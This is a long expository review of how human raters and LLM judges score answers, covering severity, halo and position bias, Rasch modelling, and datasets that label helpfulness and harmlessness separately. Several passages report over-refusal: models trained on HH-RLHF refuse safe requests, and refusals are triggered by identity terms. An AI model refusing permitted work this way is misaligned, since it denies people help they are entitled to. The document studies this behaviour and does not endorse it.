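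A simple way to look for false preferences is to give a judge the same answer twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from the small current that flows in a light sensor even in the dark. In the paper's main test, two judges each compared 102 answers with exact copies under two sets of instructions, and declared a tie every time. Of two more judges tested on the same answers, one chose a winner in 2 of 102 cases under neutral instructions. In an earlier test, the result depended on what the copies contained. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs with ordinary text but chose a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling these results would have given it a false preference rate of 67%.

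A judge can pass this test and still have a severe position bias. Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B had tied on every identical pair with ordinary text, but here it chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs and the same answer in only 2. Identical answers were evidently easy to recognise, and the position bias appeared only when the answers differed.

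Judges that can declare a tie may do so too readily, which is the pairwise version of midpoint responding. Under stricter instructions, Qwen2.5-32B stopped choosing winners between answers that met the same requirements. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model chose that answer 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it declared ties instead.

Qwen2.5-14B behaved differently from Llama on the 60 pairs. It chose the same position both times in 32 of them, but in 27 it chose the same answer in both orders. Neither position, leniency nor extreme responding can explain those 27 preferences. The answers met the same requirements, so Qwen may have been responding to their style, or to a difference in quality that the requirements didn't cover.

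## Severity and halo in ratings of the same answers

A rater's severity, or harshness, cancels out only when comparing answers that the same rater marked, and rating datasets usually combine marks from many raters who saw different answers. Researchers in educational testing have long had this problem with essay markers, and they usually estimate each rater's severity and remove it. The adjusted scores can still show halo, which is correlation among a rater's scores on different criteria beyond what the answers explain.

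### The many-facet Rasch model

John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model of 1989 treats a mark as a series of steps up the scale. Write $X_{jck}$ for the mark that rater $k$ gives answer $j$ on criterion $c$. The log odds of mark $m$ over the mark just below it are

$$\log\frac{P(X_{jck}=m)}{P(X_{jck}=m-1)} = \theta_j - \delta_c - \alpha_k - \tau_m$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of answer $j$, and $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of criterion $c$, which is high if few answers do well on it. $\alpha_k$ is the severity of rater $k$, and $\tau_m$ is the difficulty of moving up to mark $m$ from the mark below.

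Suppose marks run from 1 to 4 and the three steps have heights of −1, 0 and 1. An answer of quality 1.5 faces a criterion of difficulty 0.5. For a rater of average severity ($\alpha = 0$), the log odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the two marks are equally likely. For a harsh rater ($\alpha = 1$) they are −1, so a 4 is only about 37% as likely as a 3. Chaining the steps together gives the probability of every mark:

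| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 3.22 |
| Harsh | 13% | 37% | 37% | 13% | 2.50 |

If one answer's raw marks average 3.22 from the first rater and another's average 2.50 from the second, the model still gives both answers a quality of 1.5.

This correction works only if raters have marked some of the same answers, so that the difference between their marks on those answers shows who is harsher. If two raters share no answers and no other raters connect them, a harsh rater who marked good answers can't be distinguished from a lenient rater who marked poor ones.

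Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on summarisation. Fifteen people had scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models and human writers. Among the models, T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average. After correction for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change partly to one rater who marked harshly and kept to the middle of the scale.

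The case for the new ranking is weaker than the case for checking severity. Most raters who marked any summary of an article marked all 19, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe their analysis as a proof of concept, also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate one model for all the sources. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so the corrected averages are hard to compare.

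### Halo in the residuals

The idea of halo goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who described it in 1920 in ratings of people. To estimate halo with the Rasch model, researchers calculate a residual for each mark by subtracting the average that the model predicts for that answer, criterion and rater.

Suppose the model predicts 3.2 for clarity and 2.8 for relevance, but the rater gives the answer a 4 on both. The residuals are +0.8 and +1.2. For another answer with the same predictions, the rater gives a 2 on both, so the residuals are −1.2 and −0.8. If this pattern holds over many answers, the rater's marks for clarity and relevance rise and fall together for some reason other than the answers' estimated quality or the rater's severity. Averaging the correlations between residuals over all pairs of criteria gives one halo figure for the rater.

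A high figure doesn't prove that the rater was careless. Someone who spots a serious error that everyone else missed may be right to mark the answer down on several criteria.

The figure can also be too low. If fluent prose leads every rater to give a higher mark for relevance, the model counts the increase as quality, because all the raters agree. Language-model judges do share errors. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages. The five best agreed with one another more than with people. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with people.

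Real differences between criteria can also hide halo, because the model has only one quality value for each answer. A polished paragraph about vaccines in reply to a sorting request should get a high mark for clarity and a low one for relevance. The model predicts something in between for both, so even a perfect rater has a positive residual on clarity and a negative one on relevance. Enough answers like this would lower the correlation between the two residuals and could cancel out a real halo effect. The separation between valence and appropriateness would then be in the residuals.

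The same assumption complicates a study of residual size, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). The study used SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 machine-made news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong, Hahn and colleagues fitted the Rasch model once to the ratings of eight people and once to those of 17 open-weight judges with up to 14 billion parameters. The quality estimates from the two fits correlated at 0.37, but the average size of the residuals for each summary on each criterion correlated at only 0.15. Using just the three expert raters and the larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for residual size was still only 0.09.

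Cong and colleagues conclude that people and models find different cases hard to judge. The models' large residuals were mainly on consistency, which requires checking the article, while people's were more often on coherence, which a reader can judge from the summary alone. But a large residual doesn't necessarily mean the case was hard. Even if all 17 judges agreed that a well-written summary misstated its article, a statistical model with one quality estimate for both criteria would leave large residuals. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that structure missing from their statistical model could contribute.

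### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The essay audit *LLM Judges as Raters* applied these methods to language-model judges, with hypotheses and tests registered before data collection. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English student essays, after the twelfth model's provider cut off access partway through the study. Each judge scored every essay three times. The Portuguese essays were scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies.

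The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so it doesn't measure severity. But severity does affect which essays reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite.

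Two trained human raters marked the English essays, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest of the eleven judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. A wider range is expected with eleven judges than with two raters, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

For the Portuguese essays, the variation in total scores breaks down as follows:

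| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge and essay together | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Differences between prompts | 3.5% |
| Judge and prompt together | 1.0% |

(The essays' share depends on the sample, which the author chose to cover the range of human marks.)

The 14.3% is a judge's lasting preference for some essays over others, beyond any preference the other judges share. It includes any general liking for an essay that raises the judge's scores on all five competencies, as well as disagreements about single competencies. Correcting for severity doesn't reduce it. In the audit, subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, lowered the typical error on other essays only from 191 points to 160. Averaging repeated scores removes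 even less error, because it reduces only the 7.8%.

Two of the registered predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which judges agreed best with people, since the largest reversal was well within what chance could produce. The author had also expected model updates to change severity but not agreement with people. All five updates changed severity, one by 133 points, but four also changed agreement.

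#### Severity is not one number

Treating each judge as equally severe on every essay is a simplification. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Some of this is regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that got a generous marker. To avoid this problem, the audit grouped the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

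Severity can also differ by criterion. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine language models a ten-question survey about social media comments, covering topics such as insult, violence and hate speech. People had already answered the survey, so Sachdeva and Boudol held the human estimates for each comment and question fixed and estimated only how the models used the scale. All nine models chose the more hateful options more readily than the median human rater. They were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally less ready than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted.

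When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose hateful options. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an option over the next milder one fell by nearly half. Asking each question separately mostly preserved the models' ranking by severity, although MiniMax M2.5 shifted considerably.

#### A halo comparison that reversed

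The audit's first comparison suggested that judges have more halo than trained people, but the human baseline came from English essays with different criteria. The judges' residuals on the five Portuguese competencies correlated at 0.264 on average, compared with 0.148 for the human baseline. The difference just met the registered criterion of more than 0.10. The human figure also averaged two very different sets, one in which the raters had almost no halo (0.00 to 0.07) and one in which they had 0.26.

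The author then had the judges score those same English essays on the criteria the human raters had used, and fitted one model to everyone's marks in each set:

| | Judges' median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction had reversed, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The author withdrew the original conclusion but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check came after the first result was known.

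The estimate of halo in people also depends on which raters the model includes, which is a statistical reason not to conclude that people have more halo. The same human marks gave 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included eleven judges. With eleven judges and two people, the judges largely determine each essay's estimated quality. If a person consistently sees something in an essay that the judges don't, several of that person's residuals will shift in the same direction and count as halo, while an impression that the judges share will count as quality.

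### Scoring one criterion at a time

If a judge's score for clarity affects its score for relevance, the obvious remedy is to ask for each score separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for this reason, citing Thorndike. The essay audit tested this on 125 Portuguese essays with six of the cheaper judges. Scoring each competency in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Because the essays and judges were the same, much of the original correlation evidently came from scoring the competencies together. But some of the drop could be noise, since scores that vary more at random also correlate less.

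Other experiments show that scores for criteria rated in the same call affect one another. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo rated summaries on four criteria in one reply, and the position of coherence among the four varied. Its coherence scores agreed less with expert ratings when coherence came later in the reply.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on checklist items for medical conversations when the items were judged separately and together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the items, but all the verdicts on a conversation's checklist matched only 36% of the time. The second figure is much lower because a single changed verdict stops the whole checklist from matching. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 89% chance of matching, all ten would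 match about 30% of the time. Repeated runs of the same set-up agreed at least 98% of the time, so the changes were not just noise. They are not all halo either, since a verdict can move away from the others on the checklist as well as towards them.

Separate calls don't remove all the influence, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, describe a case where Llama-3.3-70B was asked to rate only a summary's relevance. Its reasoning mentioned missing details, which bear on relevance, but also included the criticism that the summary was "somewhat disjointed". In the terms used here, the model's judgment of appropriateness included a judgment of valence.

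To measure this spillover, Li and Chaturvedi divided texts into two groups with matched human scores on the target criterion. In the first group, the target score was close to the text's scores on other criteria, and in the second it was far from them. A judge that mixes criteria should agree with people less in the second group, where the other scores are misleading. For consistency in SummEval, the judges' correlations with human scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. Li and Chaturvedi found significant differences in most of their settings, across four kinds of text.

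Li and Chaturvedi also tested FactScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and checks each against the article. On the same texts and human scores, its correlations differed by only 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. If people's scores were less reliable for texts with uneven scores, that should have affected FactScore as well.

Reducing spillover between criteria doesn't necessarily improve scores. Mikhailov and colleagues had judges rate relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality either in one call or in separate calls. They measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to wins for the first answer, wins for the second, and ties. Separate calls lowered the average by only 0.2 points when the judges gave bare verdicts, but by 3.0 points when they also had to write reasons, and in that case every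 judge did worse. The human labels are an imperfect standard because one person labelled each pair on all five criteria. If those labels contain halo, a judge with less halo could agree with them less often.

### What this means for a general factor

Suppose ratings of clarity and relevance correlate at 0.60. This could happen if the answers' shared quality accounts for 40% of the variance in each rating and the rater's general impression for 20%, or the other way round. Adding a second rater would let us distinguish the two cases, provided the raters' impressions are independent. One rater's clarity marks would correlate with the other's relevance marks at 0.40 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, because only the answers' quality would affect both raters' marks. The factor tables for Arena-Hard came from one judge that scored every criterion in the same reply, so we can't use them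 to determine which case applies.

A single judge's errors can be mistaken for consistency. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. The internal consistency of its verdicts was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to 0.470 on average, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which offset the drop.

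Human ratings have the same ambiguity. In the summary ratings that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, a single factor fitted all four criteria well. Raters had to judge coherence from the summary "on its own", which is close to valence, and coverage against the article, which is close to appropriateness. The factor spans both, and could reflect summarisers who were good on every criterion, halo, or both. The fourth criterion, overall quality, may include the other three by definition, which would strengthen the factor further.

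The essay audit shows that some of a general factor can come from the rating procedure, since separate calls roughly halved the halo, but it can't show how much. Dividing the residual correlations by the judges' raw correlations between competencies (0.48 to 0.79) would not give halo's share, because residuals have less variance than the marks they come from. Some of what remains with separate calls may also be halo that the judges share.

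However, evaluators do distinguish between criteria. In 10.2% of the comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion, even though many of the individual verdicts were ties. The judges also distinguished between criteria, even though they gave all five verdicts in one reply. They chose the longer answer more often than people did, by 6.5 percentage points for naturalness but only 1.4 for relevance.

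None of these studies paired the same answer with different questions. The audit's judges scored each essay only under its own prompt, and the summary raters compared each summary only with its own article. The quality $\theta_j$ that remains after removing severity is therefore still the sum of an answer effect and a match effect, and the 56.7% of the variation that lay between essays also reflects both effects.

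## Data that label helpfulness and harmlessness separately

When people rate two answers for relevance and naturalness, they sometimes find one more relevant and the other more natural. The best-known datasets with separate labels cover helpfulness and harmlessness instead. Either label can depend on the answer alone, on its match with the prompt, or on both. Helpfulness is therefore not simply a measure of appropriateness, even though an answer can only help with the question someone asked, and harmlessness is not simply a measure of valence, even though a slur seems harmful anywhere.

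### Two answers to two requests

Suppose a model can give two replies. One is "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the other is a clear set of instructions for opening a door lock without a key. One user wants to get into a neighbour's house while she is away. Another user has lost the key to their own house. On scales from 0 to 4, raters might give these scores:

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
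|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's house | Refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Neighbour's house | Instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Own house | Refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Own house | Instructions | 4 | 4 |

We can split these scores in the same way as the crossed table. For harmlessness, the answer effects are +1 for the refusal and −1 for the instructions. The match effects are also one point in size, because the instructions do harm only when the burglar gets them. For helpfulness, the answer effects are two points in size and the match effects are zero, because the instructions would open either door. So in these four cells, only harmlessness depends on the match. Adding a third request, for how to boil an egg, would give helpfulness a match effect too.

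The 4 for helping a burglar follows the definition of helpfulness that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave its raters, which covers only the quality, clarity and relevance of the information. The paper's example is a detailed recipe for methamphetamine, which counts as both helpful and extremely harmful.

If raters gave one overall preference instead, most would choose the refusal for the burglar and the instructions for the homeowner, so the reward gap between the refusal and the instructions would have opposite signs for the two requests.

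### One label per conversation

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the first large public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.

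Bai and colleagues then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the mixtures ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other.

A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. To score lower, it must apply a preference that is consistently wrong for the new data. For example, a model that learned from ordinary requests to favour the fuller reply would choose the lock instructions for the burglar. A preference learned under one kind of prompt evidently carried over to another, as we would expect if the preference had a large prompt-free component.

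Bai and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as partially "anti-correlated objectives". But we can't calculate a correlation between the two labels from their data, because crowdworkers judged each pair of replies on only one of them. The conflict also depends on the request. For example, two replies to a question about pasta could differ greatly in helpfulness without differing in harmlessness.

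Models trained on both kinds of data learned both kinds of preference, and the largest did so most reliably. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that a model trained on both may first classify the request and then score the reply by the standard for that type.

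That would be easy with these data. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. At best, the measure ranked a random red-team prompt as further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and given ten harmful examples it reached 94%. The two halves also differ in subject. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the public version of the dataset, HH-RLHF, and found that the only topic the halves shared was the conversation between user and assistant itself. The helpfulness half covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half covered topics such as digital piracy and alcohol. A reward model could therefore learn to prefer refusals whenever certain subjects come up, without judging whether a refusal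 suits the request.

### Refusals that don't suit the request

The replies that crowdworkers preferred as less harmful were often poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 10% of these conversations, about 4,200, and sorted them by the model's behaviour:

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Declined for safety reasons, or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Harmless because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
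| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The collection method partly explains this. The red-teaming crowdworkers picked the worse reply and continued from it, so the data contain few examples of a good response to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to change the user's mind. Some of their early policies instead recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Anthropic has also acknowledged that crowdworkers often reward evasive replies to unethical requests, which can train models to be more harmless than helpful.

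Training on such data can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses innocent requests. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on the helpfulness half alone and then on the full dataset. They chose older models that had not had extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from these data. They tested the models on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests that merely mention sensitive words or topics:

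| Model | Refuses safe requests: helpfulness half | Refuses safe requests: full data | Refuses unsafe requests: helpfulness half | Refuses unsafe requests: full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |

With the full data, GPT-2's refusal rate rose by about 34 percentage points on safe requests and 61 on unsafe ones. So more than half of the rise on unsafe requests also occurred on safe ones, and the rest depended on whether the request was safe.

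However, a model can respond to features of a request other than its danger. When the researchers put different identity terms into otherwise similar safe requests, GPT-2 refused 92% of those with "African American" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team half of the dataset, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term cut GPT-2's refusals of safe requests from 33.7% to 23.2%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe requests from 61.2% to 49.2%. A reward model that responded to identity terms in the same way would have a large prompt-related component that had little to do with appropriateness.

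The refusal rates are rough. Chehbouni and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The models had learned to give such replies from the failed replies in the data. We can also infer little from the rates about current assistants, which are far more capable and have had different safety training.

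### Two labels for the same answers

To see how helpfulness and harmlessness labels are related, we need both for the same answers. A group at Peking University collected such data for *BeaverTails* and for a companion project described in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger *BeaverTails* release has 361,903 comparisons on each criterion.

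Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and report that its scores were "not significantly correlated" with the safety labels. This looks like good evidence that helpfulness and safety are separate qualities, because all the prompts came from red-teaming, which gave safety plenty of room to vary. Safety was also nearly unrelated to the other criteria in the Arena-Hard judgments, but it had less room to vary there.

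The lack of correlation could have other causes. Under the guidelines, raters had to treat the criteria as independent. The answers also came from Alpaca-7B, a weak early model, so some of the unsafe answers were probably unhelpful too, which would offset cases like the methamphetamine recipe. With a stronger model, unsafe answers might be consistently more informative.

The reward model's scores also include a constant for each prompt that comparisons don't determine. Suppose every unsafe answer scores one point higher than a safe answer to the same prompt, with equal numbers of each. If the constants have a standard deviation of 3 and nothing else varies, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it is unsafe is 0.16 across all answers. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

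Separate questions may be easier for raters to agree on. In Dai and colleagues' project, raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. We would expect this if people agree fairly well about each quality but weigh the two differently. Yet in the larger *BeaverTails* release, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single preference in Dai and colleagues' project. Raters in the two projects compared different answers, so this isn't a direct test, but separate labels evidently don't guarantee higher agreement.

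The raters also needed training to separate the two criteria. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote guides explaining the difference. They then tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who reached 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. Some of the separation in the final labels may come from the guides and the selection, and untrained raters might mix the two criteria more.

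### Does harmlessness depend on the answer alone?

*BeaverTails* defines harmlessness as a property of the question and answer together. In one example, Alpaca-7B answered "How do we get rid of homeless people?" by suggesting affordable housing and mental health support. A filter that scored only the question might block it. Ji and colleagues instead propose judging whether the answer removes the risk in the question, and generating another answer if it doesn't. In principle, this avoids refusing everyone who mentions a dangerous subject. They tested their filter on 140 red-team prompts, which doesn't measure how often it would reject good answers to innocent prompts.

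Instructions for language-model judges can also cover both harm that is visible in the response alone and harm that depends on the request. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge sees the conversation as well as the response, and has to consider whether the response is offensive, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives sensitive advice without care. A judge could often spot an offensive response without seeing the request, but it would need the request to tell whether instructions for opening a lock would help a burglar.

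These instructions show what raters and judges should consider, but not how much they use the question. A rater who marks every mention of weapons as harmful would often agree with one who thinks carefully about the user's purpose. To tell them apart, we would need harmlessness ratings for the same answer to different questions. Stock refusals offer a small natural test because models use nearly the same words to refuse many requests. Raters would probably call "I can't help with that" harmless in most cases, but a careful rater might call it harmful if someone had asked how to stop heavy bleeding.

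### Combining two scores into one

A developer with two scores still has to decide which answer to reward. One option is a weighted sum. If $h$ is helpfulness, $s$ is harmlessness and $\nu$ is a fixed weight, the combined score is

$$r(x,y) = h(x,y) + \nu\, s(x,y)$$

In the lock example, any weight $\nu$ above 1 gives the right choices. For the burglar, the refusal scores $4\nu$ and the instructions score 4. For the homeowner, the refusal still scores $4\nu$, but the instructions score $4 + 4\nu$.

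Suppose raters had judged harmlessness without looking at the request, and had given the refusal a 4 and the instructions a 2 in both cases. The instructions would then lead by $4 - 2\nu$ under both requests, so they would score higher for both the burglar and the homeowner if $\nu$ were below 2, and lower for both if it were above 2. A weighted sum can favor different responses to the two requests only if at least one of the reward gaps changes with the request.

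Another option is to set a minimum harmlessness score as a constraint and pick the most helpful answer that meets it. With a minimum of 2 and the original scores, the burglar gets a refusal and the homeowner gets instructions. If the harmlessness scores did not depend on the request, this method would also treat both users alike.

The third option, gating, lets the weight depend on the request, much as Bai and colleagues suspect their mixed models do. Even if the instructions score 2 on harmlessness in both cases, a weight of 3 for the burglar puts the refusal ahead by two points, while a weight of 1 for the homeowner puts the instructions ahead by two. However, the gate may respond to the wrong features of the request, such as identity terms.

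None of these methods requires the two labels to be statistically independent. With the weighted sum, a point of harmlessness is worth the same amount of helpfulness for every request. With the constraint, no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe answer, and extra safety beyond the limit is worth nothing. Gating can vary the trade-off between requests, provided the model can tell the requests apart.

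#### The constraint in practice

Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data, with a higher cost for more harmful answers, and use a limit on the cost as a constraint. Rankings alone would leave an unknown constant in the costs for each prompt, so a limit of zero could be strict for one prompt and lax for another. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point because training treats the cost as the log odds that the answer is unsafe. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that it is unsafe, a cost of 2 about 88%, and a cost of −2 about 12%. The helpfulness rewards have no such labels to fix their zero.

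Dai and colleagues limit the average cost because enforcing the limit on every possible answer would be hard. Three answers with costs of −3, −3 and 5 would meet a limit of zero, for example, because their average is −0.33, even though the third is almost certainly unsafe. In the second and third rounds of training, they lowered the limit to −3. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit.

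During training, the policy maximises the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the average cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At any given moment, the objective is therefore a weighted sum with the same weight for every prompt. The policy can respond to the burglar and the homeowner differently only because the cost model scores the question and answer together.

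In the group's own tests, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5% after three rounds, and people also rated the replies as more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with weighted sums using seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one, with GPT-4 as the judge.

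Ji and colleagues also compared training on separate labels with training on one mixed preference. Against the original Alpaca-7B, the model with separate labels won 85.6% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness, while the model with mixed labels won 65.1% and 68.6%. But only the model with separate labels had the adjustable multiplier, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a successor dataset, also reports better results with two labels than with one, but its training methods also differed between the two approaches.

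The reward and cost models are still used as evaluators. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses them to score newer training methods for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any general bias in the models toward certain answers could therefore affect those results too.

#### When preferences for refusals cancel out

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried giving reward models more information about the HH-RLHF replies. They added each reply's length, its toxicity, whether it contained a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt. Their best model chose the preferred reply in 72% of pairs from the text alone. Here is its accuracy with each addition:

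| Information added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Refusal | 74% |
| Length | 75% |
| Similarity to the prompt | 77% |
| Toxicity | 78% |
| All four | 83% |

Similarity is the only measure that compares the reply with the prompt, and it helped about as much as toxicity. But it is a crude measure of appropriateness because a reply can stay on the subject without answering the question. For example, the refusal "I can't tell you how to open a lock" is close in meaning to a request for instructions on opening one.

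Oprea and Bâra also found signs of refusal in 72% to 73% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, and concluded that refusal doesn't strongly distinguish them. That rate is implausibly high for a dataset of mostly ordinary requests, so their marker probably catches many phrases that aren't refusals.

Even with a perfect marker, equal rates could hide a strong preference about refusals that depends entirely on the request. Suppose refusals win 80% of comparisons with full answers on dangerous requests and 20% on innocent ones, with equal numbers of each. They would win half overall, so we would need to look at dangerous and innocent requests separately.

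### How consistent are harm ratings?

Gating depends on reliable judgments of how dangerous a request is, but people's judgments can vary with the wording. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 without seeing any answer. They identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing the reactor's automatic shutdown.

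Averaging over many raters would not remove these errors as it would random ones, because the less consistent half of the raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A rater's severity and general view of a request's danger cancel out when the rater compares two answers to that request. They still affect the results when raters label single answers safe or unsafe, or when developers use the ratings to decide which requests need more caution.

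### From two labels to one preference

Collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness let Anthropic train the starting models for *Constitutional AI* (2022) on the helpfulness data alone and add harmlessness by other means. The *BeaverTails* labels also show that trained annotators can judge the same answer to be both helpful and harmful when asked about each quality separately.

That doesn't show that people keep the two apart when they give a single preference. One rater might prefer to refuse the burglar after weighing the helpfulness of the instructions against the harm, while another might just feel that the refusal is the better reply. Both would make the same choice, so their choices alone would not train a reward model to store two qualities. A better test would collect ratings of helpfulness, ratings of harmlessness and overall preferences from the same people for the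 same pairs of answers. It would then check whether the two ratings predict the overall preference, and whether their weights change between dangerous and innocent requests.

Even a clear result would apply only to helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters could weigh the two separately and still rate every fluent answer higher on both.

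## Experiments that swap, remove or rewrite the question

Experiments that keep the answer but change the question can show whether an evaluator checks each answer against its question or just favors fluent answers. Ordinary datasets can't distinguish the two. Nearly all such experiments use reward models or language-model judges, because a model will score any combination of prompt and answer, however odd.

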